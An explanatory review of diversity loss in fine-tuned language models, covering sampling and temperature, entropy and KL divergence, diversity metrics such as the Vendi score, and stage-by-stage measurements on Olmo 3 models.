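# Diversity loss and reduced exploration in fine-tuned language models

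## How a language model produces varied answers, and what fine-tuning changes

A language model is a program that continues text. In pretraining, developers train it on a very large body of general text to produce a base model. They then fine-tune the base model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, preferences or rewards. The chatbots most people use are fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning makes a model far more useful, but it also tends to make its answers to the same request more alike. Researchers call this diversity loss, diversity collapse or mode collapse.

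In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) sampled 100 metaphors about time from Meta's base model Llama 3.1 8B. The metaphors varied widely, comparing time to anything from a rubber band to a worm. They also fine-tuned the model on 950 general instructions with answers, plus 35 metaphors. Only one of the 35 was about time, and it compared time to a sandwich. Yet of 100 new metaphors from the fine-tuned model, 48 compared time to a river.

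The comparison is flawed because the two models received different prompts. Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so the base model had to complete the phrase "Here is a metaphor about time", while the fine-tuned model received a plain request. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the phrase, the base model produced river metaphors 87% of the time. Some of the difference therefore comes from the prompt, and the base model already leaned towards rivers. Time is also an unusually uniform topic. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found a river in 80.5% of 750 time metaphors from 15 models, but time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

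West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, ran a cleaner test that used the same wording for every model. They asked Llama 3.1 base and four fine-tuned versions of it for a random integer from 0 to 10, and collected 1,500 usable answers from each. The base model's answers were fairly evenly spread, with 7 slightly more common than the rest. All four fine-tuned versions favoured 7 much more strongly, and Meta's own version gave it most of the time. By a standard measure, the fine-tuned models' answers were roughly ten or more times as far from a uniform spread as the base model's.

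Newer models still produce repetitive stories. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports that 66.6% of 20,000 short stories from four recent models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-Mini, contained some combination of the name "Elias", a lighthouse and the job of keeper. Without base models for comparison, we can't tell from this figure what causes the repetition.

### Sampling and temperature

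A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process until it picks an end marker.

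The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If a model gives "river" a probability of 0.7 after "Time is a", and then gives "that" 0.5, the opening "river that" has a probability of 0.35. The next-token probabilities therefore determine a distribution over every possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, a rule like this that assigns a probability to each possible action is called a policy. Separate calls to a model are independent draws from the policy. The model has no record of its answers in other calls, so it cannot deliberately avoid repeating them, and any variety between calls has to come from the distribution.

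A user can change the spread of the probabilities without changing the model, usually by setting the temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax. This raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at temperature 1. At temperature 2, the software takes their square roots and rescales them, which gives 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. At temperature 0.5, it squares them instead, which gives 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 after rescaling.

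| Temperature | "river" | "thief" | "rope" | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.907 | 0.074 | 0.019 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.523 | 0.279 | 0.198 | 1.02 |

Many studies also use top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest. At temperature 1 and a p of 0.9, it would discard "rope" in the example.

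Raising the temperature can't always restore the variety that fine-tuning removes, because the distribution is sometimes too lopsided. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls for a random integer from 1 to 100. When instructed to choose between options with stated odds, the model sometimes gave the leading option a logit more than 14 above the next, which makes it over a million times as probable. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70/30 split would take a temperature near 17, and OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. A higher temperature also raises the probability of bad tokens along with good ones. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the models it fine-tuned on example responses, higher temperatures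 lowered the judged quality of stories and past a certain point added no variety.

### Entropy and KL divergence

The last column of the table gives the entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread. To compute it, multiply each probability by its own logarithm, add up the results and reverse the sign:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.33, and a coin that always lands heads has 0. The exponential of the entropy is often easier to interpret. It is about 2.2 for the example at temperature 1, so the three tokens are as spread out as 2.2 equally likely tokens would be. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) applies the same idea to whole responses. Its "branching factor" is the exponential of the average entropy per token, which gives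 the effective number of plausible next steps. Fine-tuning concentrates the probability early in the response.

Entropy depends on what is counted, because two stories can differ in nearly every token and still have the same plot. Springer and colleagues therefore had a second language model label stories by location, genre and six other attributes, and computed the entropy of the labels. For a model with 2.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), the average entropy fell from 8.56 to 6.88 after fine-tuning on a broad set of instructions.

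Entropy describes one distribution. KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

The KL divergence between two distributions p and q is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, and it depends on which distribution comes first. Suppose that, when asked for a metaphor, people say "river" half the time and "thief" half the time, while a model says "river" 99% of the time and "thief" 1%. The divergence is 1.61 nats from the people to the model and 0.64 nats from the model to the people.

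The two figures differ because the formula averages over the first distribution. Half of the people's answers are "thief", which the model almost never gives, and this makes the first figure large. The model's own answers are nearly all "river", which people also give often, so the near-absence of "thief" has little effect on the second figure. If the model dropped "thief" completely, the divergence from people to model would become infinite, while the divergence from model to people would be only 0.69. Training that minimises the divergence from the data to the model therefore penalises missing answers. Minimising the divergence from the model to a target mostly penalises answers that the target would rarely give, so the trained model can still lack some of the target's answers. Fine-tuning can use either direction, but the direction alone does not determine how varied the trained model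 will be.

### Three methods of fine-tuning

A base model continues a text whether or not the continuation is a useful answer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The largest Llama 3.1 base model answers George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3, a fine-tuned model built on the same base, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Developers turn a base model into a fine-tuned one with three main methods, often in this order.

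Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with example responses written by people or other language models. Training raises the probability of each token in the example, given the prompt and the tokens before it. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy, the average of −ln q over those tokens, where q is the model's probability for the token. For a token with a probability of 0.1, −ln q is 2.30, and for one with a probability of 0.5, it is 0.69. The cross-entropy equals the KL divergence from the data to the model plus the entropy of the data. Training cannot change the entropy of the data, so lowering the cross-entropy also lowers the KL divergence. Giving probability to an equally good response that is not in the data does not lower the cross-entropy. Because probabilities must sum to one, raising the probability of the example lowers the total probability of other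 responses.

Preference optimization starts from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a judgment of which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use these comparisons to fit a reward model that scores responses. Usually, the difference between two scores determines the probability that a judge prefers one response to the other, so a response that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred. The developers then train the language model to maximize its score minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the model in training to a reference model, normally a copy from before this stage. Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model. It widens the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, each measured relative to the reference model. Lambert contrasts both methods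 with SFT, which works token by token, whereas preference training works on whole responses and also gives the model examples of what to avoid. Neither method rewards a model for giving a different answer the next time.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or code with tests. The model samples answers, the program typically gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, and training makes the correct answers more probable. Many versions compare several answers to the same problem and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If all the answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the comparison. A correct method that the model never samples cannot be rewarded, so the variety of the model's answers affects what training can reinforce.

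### Narrow and broad fine-tuning

Companies that build general assistants apply these methods to a broad mixture of conversations, code, mathematics and other material, and the whole process is called post-training. Narrow fine-tuning uses data or rewards from a single task, domain or source. Customers of these companies often do it, as do safety researchers who want to give a model a particular trait.

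The essay *Narrow finetuning is different* gives reasons why results from narrow training may not carry over to broad training. Narrow training leaves most of the model's behaviour out of the objective, so nothing restrains how that behaviour changes. Ideas from the training data can also surface where they do not belong. One of the essay's writers had trained models on documents containing false claims, and the models brought up those claims in conversations that barely touched on them. Mixing the documents with generic text appeared to reduce the problem. The essay acknowledges that post-training at the leading companies is also much narrower than pretraining, so the difference between narrow and broad training is one of degree.

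Most studies of diversity loss, including the one by West and Potts, cover broad post-training, so applying their results to a model trained on one narrow source requires further argument.

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic can make a model's answers more varied if the training data is varied. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) trained four small models that had already been through general fine-tuning on people's answers to three social surveys. At the start, three of the four were markedly more repetitive than the human respondents. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human level of variety. By contrast, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that training the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models on responses from just two teacher models caused a steep drop in variety during supervised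 fine-tuning. Survey answers from many people contain disagreement that may be missing from the responses of two teacher models.

### Model collapse and the questions that remain

Diversity loss is easy to confuse with model collapse, partly because it is also called "mode collapse". Model collapse is the degradation that occurs when developers repeatedly train new models on text generated by earlier ones. Rare answers disappear first. For example, an answer with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100, in which case a model trained only on that sample has no example of it to learn from. Over many rounds, the unusual parts of the original distribution disappear. Diversity loss, by contrast, can result from a single round of fine-tuning, even on text that people wrote. The two can occur together, because developers often fine-tune on the output of other models,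 and Fortier and colleagues note that a student model can inherit and amplify a teacher's lack of variety.

None of the three training methods is designed to reduce variety, but variety still falls. The training data, the objective and the base model's existing tendencies could each contribute, and their relative importance may differ between training on examples and training on rewards.

It is also unclear whether losing variety means losing exploration. *PRISM* (2026) treats the two as closely linked: when repeated samples follow the same path, rare but better answers become harder to find, and training on rewards has fewer distinct answers to learn from. Bandit theory, the study of repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs, defines exploration more strictly, as choosing an action partly to learn from the result. Theorists judge a learner by its regret, the reward it loses by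 not choosing the best action from the start. A model can give varied answers by chance without learning anything from them.

Many systems that learn by exploring estimate their own uncertainty and use that estimate to decide what to try next. A language model can output a confidence estimate when prompted. The remaining question is whether this estimate could also guide exploration, and whether it still could after fine-tuning.

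## How output diversity is measured, and how much is lost at each stage of training

How much variety a model has lost depends on what researchers measure, because two answers can share almost no words and mean the same thing, or use nearly the same words and contradict each other. Researchers usually calculate several scores from the same set of answers, and a higher score means the answers differ more.

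### Lexical, semantic and logical diversity

Lexical diversity is variety in wording. Researchers measure it by counting n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens, and checking how many of them are different. Longer texts repeat more n-grams by chance, so many studies correct for length with a score called expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD):

EAD = U / (V × [1 − ((V − 1) / V)^T])

Here U is the number of different n-grams in the answers, T is the total number of n-grams and V is the size of the model's vocabulary. The denominator is the average number of different items in T random draws from V equally likely ones. With T = 1,000 and V = 100,000, it is 995, so a set of answers with 300 different n-grams would score 0.30.

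Semantic diversity is how much a set of answers varies in meaning. A separate model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Researchers compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Semantic diversity is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers.

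Logical diversity is the extent to which answers disagree. A classifier takes two sentences and estimates the probabilities that one implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication, average the result over all pairs and subtract that average from one. A score near 0 means the answers imply each other, 1 means they are logically neutral, and above 1 means contradictions outweigh implications.

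"The shop opens at nine" and "You can go in from 9 a.m." share few words but mean nearly the same thing. "The shop opens at nine" and "The shop opens at ten" contradict each other, though they differ by only one word and their embeddings are probably close.

The scores can also move in opposite directions during training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that, on a set of story prompts, fine-tuning raised the lexical diversity of one Olmo 3 model from 0.23 to 0.80 while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories became more alike even though their wording became more varied, so a study that only counted n-grams would have reported a gain in diversity.

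Embeddings miss some kinds of repetition too. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) looks at two features of stories, the emotional arc and the type of opening. Both became more uniform after fine-tuning, even with training methods that aim to preserve diversity. Researchers had judged those methods by the diversity of wording and embeddings.

### The Vendi score

An average distance of 0.12 is hard to interpret. The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different answers, much as the exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of equally likely tokens. For K answers, the researcher makes a K-by-K table of the similarity between every pair and divides every entry by K. The next step is to find the eigenvalues of the table, which show how much of it each independent pattern of similarity accounts for. These are never negative and they sum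 to one, so they can take the place of probabilities in the entropy formula:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Suppose a model produces 16 answers, 12 of them copies of one text and four copies of another, and the two texts have a similarity of zero. The table contains a 12-by-12 block of ones and a 4-by-4 block of ones, with zeros everywhere else. Dividing the table by 16 gives eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, and the other 14 are zero. The entropy is 0.75 × 0.288 + 0.25 × 1.386, or 0.562, and its exponential is about 1.75, so the 16 answers count as about 1.75 distinct ones.

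A split of eight and eight would score 2. Sixteen copies of one text would score 1, and 16 texts with no similarity to each other would score 16. Real answers to the same prompt are usually somewhat similar, which lowers the score. If the two texts in the example had a similarity of 0.5, the score would be about 1.58.

The average distance in the original example is 0.40, because 48 of the 120 possible pairs contain one text from each group. Studies often calculate this average and the Vendi score from the same embeddings, so the two are not independent evidence when they agree.

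### Variety within a prompt and across prompts

Any of these scores can describe repeated answers to one prompt or single answers to many prompts. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They calculated per-input diversity by scoring each prompt's 16 answers as a set and averaging the 500 scores. For cross-input diversity, they took the first answer to each prompt and scored those 500 answers as a single set.

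A model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt has no per-input diversity, but its cross-input diversity can still be high because the prompts are about different things. Cross-input diversity falls when a model repeats the same phrases, structure or opinions in response to unrelated prompts.

Kirk and colleagues used both measures to compare supervised fine-tuning with RLHF on a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. They trained models on the narrow task of summarising Reddit posts, using about 120,000 posts with summaries and 64,000 human judgments of which summary was better. They also examined models that other researchers had trained on the broad task of following general instructions. In both cases, RLHF started from the supervised model and included the usual KL penalty.

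RLHF gave much lower per-input diversity than supervised fine-tuning. It also reduced cross-input diversity, but by less and only on some measures. But the RLHF models performed better on unfamiliar inputs, such as news articles for a model trained to summarise Reddit posts. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between generalisation and diversity. Their comparison starts from the supervised models, so it does not measure how much diversity supervised fine-tuning had already removed from the base model.

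*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) examines supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training in a controlled series of models. It distinguishes the diversity of next-token predictions from the diversity of complete outputs, and reports that the two training steps affect them differently. Either kind of diversity can be high while the other is low, because a model may give "big" and "large" similar probabilities throughout a story without the choice affecting the plot, while one uncertain token near the beginning can lead to a different plot.

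*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) found that the branching factor often decreases over the course of a response, which means the model's text becomes more predictable as it goes on.

### Losses at each stage of Olmo 3

Earlier studies disagreed about which stage of training reduces diversity most. Some attributed repetitive stories to DPO, and others attributed uniform creative writing to the reward step. For reasoning problems, the suspected cause was supervised fine-tuning. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) reports that the chance of finding a correct answer in several attempts can fall during this stage. These studies used different models and training data, so their results are hard to compare.

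The Olmo 3 models allow a closer comparison because the Allen Institute for AI released their training data and a saved copy of the model (a checkpoint) after every stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compares 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters. One is the base model, and the other 12 come from three lines of training.

The Think and Instruct lines both go through broad post-training. The Think line learns to write out its reasoning before answering. Its supervised stage uses about 2.3 million examples from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It then goes through DPO on about 200,000 pairs of responses, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on about 105,000 prompts, without a KL penalty. The Instruct line answers directly. Its supervised stage uses about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including three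 versions of OpenAI's GPT models. It then goes through DPO on about 260,000 pairs and the same kind of reinforcement learning.

The RL-Zero line skips the first two stages and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Five of its six checkpoints come from narrow training with rewards for mathematics, code or following instructions, and the sixth comes from training with a general mixture of rewards.

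The researchers gave each model prompts from 15 tasks, including summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. They sampled 16 responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, and removed any written reasoning so that the scores covered only the final answers. The table shows the change in semantic diversity at each stage, averaged over the 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

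| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Average semantic diversity fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the final Think model's Vendi score was only 1.3, equivalent to little more than one distinct solution among 16.

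The loss varied a lot between tasks. The Think line lost 78% of its diversity on the contested questions and 79% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but only 38% on geometry problems. The researchers suggest that easier problems with one dominant method lose the most, and that two teachers cannot supply the range of opinions that contested questions call for.

DPO removed much more variety from the Instruct line than from the Think line. The researchers attribute this to the Think model having already lost most of its variety, so that the preferred and rejected responses were both close to what it would normally produce and DPO had little left to remove. Reinforcement learning then slightly raised semantic diversity in the Think line and slightly lowered it in the Instruct line, although the method was the same. These results are averages, and the changes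 on some benchmarks were larger. On GSM8K, the Instruct line regained 21 percentage points during DPO and then lost 37 during reinforcement learning.

The RL-Zero result suggests that training on rewards does not have to remove much variety, but most of these models had also improved little. On GSM8K, they solved between 50% and 61% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for the final Instruct model and 93% for the final Think model. A model that behaves much as it did before training would probably keep its variety.

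This line also gives some evidence about narrow fine-tuning. Training on mathematics alone left the diversity of stories almost unchanged, at 0.543 compared with 0.540. The shorter run on code lowered semantic diversity on a set of general instructions from 0.319 to 0.178, even though the rewards were unrelated to those instructions. The Vendi score for the same responses fell only from 2.2 to 2.1, so the size of that side effect is uncertain.

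### What the Olmo 3 comparison can establish

The table's 38% loss for the Instruct line combines the effects of two rounds of supervised training. The line started from the Think model, which had already lost 62% of its diversity in supervised fine-tuning on narrow data, and then recovered part of that loss during further training on broader data. The researchers estimate that this second round recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. They had no model trained on the Instruct data directly from the base model, so they cannot say how much diversity the broader data would have removed on their own.

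The two datasets also differ in several ways at once. The Instruct data have more sources, contain no written reasoning and include examples of calling external software, and the preference pairs differ too. The researchers compared existing models instead of training new ones with a single factor changed. Their claim that the composition of the data "co-varies" with the location of the loss is accurate, but their conclusion makes the stronger claim that a narrow set of teachers drives the steep early fall. Supporting that claim would require an experiment that varies only the number of teachers.

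The researchers report that the Think line lost more diversity than the Instruct line during supervised fine-tuning on all 15 tasks, but their results by task show this clearly on only 12. The two lines are level on one programming task, and the Instruct line lost more on two tasks that test how well a model follows requests.

The study's other limitations are less important. The developers recommend a temperature of 1 for the base model, but the study used a lower one, which reduced that model's semantic diversity by 11% on average. The drop from the base model would have been somewhat larger if each model had used its recommended setting. Six of the 15 tests overlap noticeably with the training data, but the pattern was the same on the other nine. All the models have the same design and size, so the percentages may not hold for other model families.

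### Changing the format without changing the model

A fine-tuned model can lose diversity because its weights have changed or because people use it in a different format. To test one part of the format, the researchers made the Think models answer without reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning section at the start of each response. They concluded that this did not restore diversity on any task. Their results mostly support this conclusion for mathematics, programming and general instructions, but not for summaries.

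| Task | Base | Final Think model | Reasoning suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.052 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.411 | 0.117 | 0.060 |
| Stories | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.245 |

Suppressing the reasoning restored most of the lost semantic diversity on Reddit posts and a good part of it on one of the two sets of news articles. The summaries also got worse. The share of the Think model's summaries that a language model judge preferred to the reference summaries fell from 38% to 13%, from 98% to 50% and from 96% to 74% on the three tasks. The extra variety may therefore consist largely of poor summaries. The models had also not been trained to skip their reasoning, so the test may be weak evidence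 of how a model trained to answer directly would behave.

The format of the prompt has a clearer effect. Chat models normally receive a request inside a template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that mark where the conversation starts and who is speaking. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) compared this template with a plain version of the same request in five models that had been through broad fine-tuning, without changing their weights. Across nine tasks, the plain request gave more varied answers in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. For one set of short stories, it doubled the semantic diversity of Meta's Llama 3 8B, from 0.19 to 0.38.

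When Yun and colleagues asked for 1,024 random news headlines, the full template produced mostly science stories, while the plain request also produced plenty about sport, health and politics. In formats between these two, replacing the special tokens with meaningless ones increased variety only a little, and even the ordinary words "user" and "assistant" made the answers less varied than a request with no markers. With the template, entropy was lower from the first few tokens. The researchers suggest that the model has learned to associate these markers with a narrow style of response.

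This complicates the claim in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that changes at the time of use cannot solve the problem alone, because a fine-tuned model can evidently still produce some of the missing variety if the prompt looks less like its training data. As with the metaphors about time, comparing a base model on a plain prompt with a chat model on a template changes both the model and the prompt format. Yun and colleagues did not use base models in this comparison, so their results do not show how much of the base model's variety a plain prompt restores. Leaving out the template can also reduce performance. In a separate experiment, they trained the same model with different formats and found that using the same format in training and testing was important for mathematics and for instructions with strict requirements, but mattered little for factual questions.

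### Separating lost errors from lost alternatives

Base models make many different mistakes, so a model that learns to avoid mistakes will score lower on diversity even if it keeps every correct method it had. To separate this effect from a loss of diversity among correct responses, the researchers tested the Olmo 3 models on six tasks with answers that a program can check. They calculated semantic diversity for all 16 responses and again for only the correct ones. If the fall in diversity disappears when only correct responses count, it came from removing errors, but if it remains, the correct responses have become more alike.

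The table shows the results of this method for the base model and the final Instruct model. The last column is the fall among correct responses divided by the fall among all responses, calculated here from the published scores.

| Task | All responses, base to Instruct | Correct responses, base to Instruct | Share of the fall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable rules (IFEval) | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
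| Algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

On HumanEval, nearly all of the loss comes from removing faulty programs. On IFEval, where the base model already met the rules fairly often, nearly all of it is narrowing among acceptable responses. The other four tasks fall in between, with such narrowing making up more than half of the loss. The researchers' percentages put the tasks in a similar order, except that they attribute only 38% of the loss on MBPP to narrowing. Their scores imply about 62% for the Instruct model and 65% for the Think model, so the 38% may be the share due to removing errors, reported by mistake.

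Another measure supports the higher figure for MBPP. It breaks each correct program into small structural pieces, ignoring the text itself, and calculates what proportion of the pieces two programs do not share. For the final Think model, this proportion fell from 0.93 to 0.59 on MBPP but only from 0.59 to 0.53 on HumanEval.

The method needs at least two correct responses to a prompt, and the base model produces two for fewer prompts than the fine-tuned models do. This weakens the comparison, because the models' averages do not cover exactly the same problems, and the base model's average probably covers easier ones.

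Variety among errors can also make a model look more diverse than it is. After the longer run of reinforcement learning on code, one RL-Zero model solved about two-thirds of the HumanEval problems on its first attempt. Its semantic diversity was higher than the base model's across all responses (0.439 compared with 0.411), but lower among correct responses (0.071 compared with 0.123).

### Counting only good answers

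Another approach is to count the distinct, usable answers in a fixed number of samples. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, call this effective semantic diversity. Their main test used 108 programming tasks that specified a function's input but left its purpose open. They sampled 32 programs for each task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result for every test input, and two valid programs counted as the same if they returned identical results on all of them. In its simplest form, the score is the number of distinct valid programs divided by the number of samples.

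Suppose two models each write 32 programs. The first writes eight valid ones, all different, and the second writes 28 valid ones, of which only 14 are different. The first model's valid programs are more varied, but it scores 8/32, or 0.25, while the second scores 14/32, or 0.44. Someone collecting ideas for programs would get more of them from the second model.

Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in several families of Llama models, all with broad post-training. They reported the differences as effect sizes, which divide the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. An effect size above 0.8 is conventionally large. Compared with models that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, models trained with reinforcement learning scored 2.29 lower on an embedding-based measure that ignores quality, but 2.49 higher on effective semantic diversity. Among valid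 programs alone, the reinforcement learning models were less varied, by 3.12. They produced more duplicates among their valid programs, but so many more of their programs were valid that they still scored higher on effective semantic diversity. Preference-tuned models as a group, which also include those trained with DPO, showed the same pattern with smaller effects.

The researchers repeated the test with 100 creative writing prompts, using GPT-4.1 mini to judge the quality of the stories and how similar they were to each other. The reinforcement learning models again scored lower than the supervised ones on variety alone, but higher when the score also included quality. Larger models did somewhat better than smaller ones on the combined score.

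These results depend on how the score weighs quality against variety. Most of the programming comparisons appear to use a pairwise version of the score, which counts a valid program and a broken one as different, so broken programs can raise a model's score somewhat. In the writing test, a judge that preferred the polished style of fine-tuned models would raise their combined scores even if their stories were no more original. The programming result is stronger because it relies on running the programs, but a program counts as valid if it returns anything, even if it isn't interesting or useful.

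The results of Shypula et al. and Kirk et al. therefore don't directly conflict. RLHF can make responses to the same prompt more alike and still increase the number of different good responses in a fixed sample. This is most likely when the starting model often fails. If nearly all of its responses are already acceptable, RLHF has few failures to remove, and greater similarity means fewer distinct good answers.

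### When a fall in diversity is no loss

When a problem has one correct answer, variety among final answers is only useful as protection against mistakes. Majority voting uses this variety by taking the most common answer from several samples. On GSM8K, voting over 16 samples raised the Olmo 3 base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%. The final Think model had lost most of the variety that makes voting useful and gained only 0.4 percentage points, but its accuracy on a single attempt was already 93%, higher than the base model's with 16.

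Diversity loss matters more when two models are equally accurate. On algebra problems, the Think model with its reasoning suppressed and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics both solved about 49% on the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and it gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for the Think model. Varied methods can thus be valuable even when only one final answer is correct.

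Voting does not help when the most common answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, it lowered the accuracy of every model, including the base model, because the most common answer tended to be the misconception the question was designed to test. A model whose answers concentrated further on that misconception would make the same mistake more consistently.

There is less reason to welcome a fall in variety in stories, because they have no single correct answer. A judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but both models had lost 63% of their semantic diversity on this task. The judge compared stories in pairs, so could not penalise a model for telling much the same story in its other 15 samples. The training therefore helps someone who wants one good story, but may not help someone who wants 16 different ideas.

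*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* acknowledges that none of its measures can identify which opinions on contested questions have disappeared. A model could score high by expressing one opinion in 16 very different ways, or score low by giving 16 similar-sounding answers that still cover the main positions. To identify the missing opinions, researchers would have to label the position each answer takes.

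## Why training on a narrow set of examples narrows the outputs

Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the loss of variety in the Olmo 3 Think line. This is surprising because supervised fine-tuning minimises the KL divergence from the data to the model, which penalises a model for missing answers that appear in the data. Researchers call this direction of the divergence "mode-covering", where a mode is a peak in a distribution, such as one common type of answer. They call the opposite direction "mode-seeking", because a model can score fairly well on it by producing only one type of answer.

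*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that SFT caused more forgetting in its experiments than reinforcement learning did, where forgetting is the loss of abilities that a model had before fine-tuning. This contradicts what Lambert describes as the naive expectation, that SFT should keep more of a model's old behaviour because reinforcement learning minimises the second direction.

### What the model has to cover

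The expectation fails because SFT makes the model cover the fine-tuning data, and the base model's other answers are not in the objective at all. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, worked through the simplest case. Suppose a share β of a model's responses are of an old kind and the rest are of a new kind, with no overlap between the two. If the training data contain only the new kind, the divergence that SFT minimises is

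KL(data‖model) = ln [1 / (1 − β)] + KL(data‖model's new responses)

The second term measures how well the model imitates the new responses, and β does not affect it. The first term is 0.69 when half of the model's responses are old, 0.11 when a tenth are, and zero only when none are. Training therefore drives the share of old responses toward zero, however good they were. If a share λ of the training data consists of old responses, the loss is lowest when β equals λ, so a dataset with 10% old responses would keep them at 10% of the model's output.

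Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also found that the mode-seeking direction keeps the old responses. However, their target for that objective already included the old responses, while the SFT objective used only new data. This difference in targets accounts for part of the contrast.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar result for problem-solving strategies. If SFT runs to convergence, the model assigns nonzero probability only to the strategies that the demonstrations support most. Real training stops earlier, and its effect depends on which teacher and student are paired. A model from the Gemma family trained on demonstrations from Qwen3-32B forgot much more broadly than a smaller Qwen3 model, whose style was closer to the teacher's.

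The same objective preserves variety when the data are varied. Skobelev and colleagues measured variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to a prompt are the same. They proved that the model's collision probability differs from the data's by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the data to the model. If people give ten equally common answers, their collision probability is 0.1. With a divergence of 0.01, the model's collision probability is at most 0.2, equivalent to at least five equally common answers. The guarantee is weak for very open tasks. If people give 1,000 equally common answers, the same divergence guarantees the equivalent of only about ten.

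In practice, the fine-tuned models came closer to the data than this. Before fine-tuning, the four models had collision rates between 0.74 and 1.64 times the human rate on programming problems, using a version of the measure that counts partial similarity. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved the rates towards the human level from both sides, so a model that had been more varied than the human solutions became less varied.

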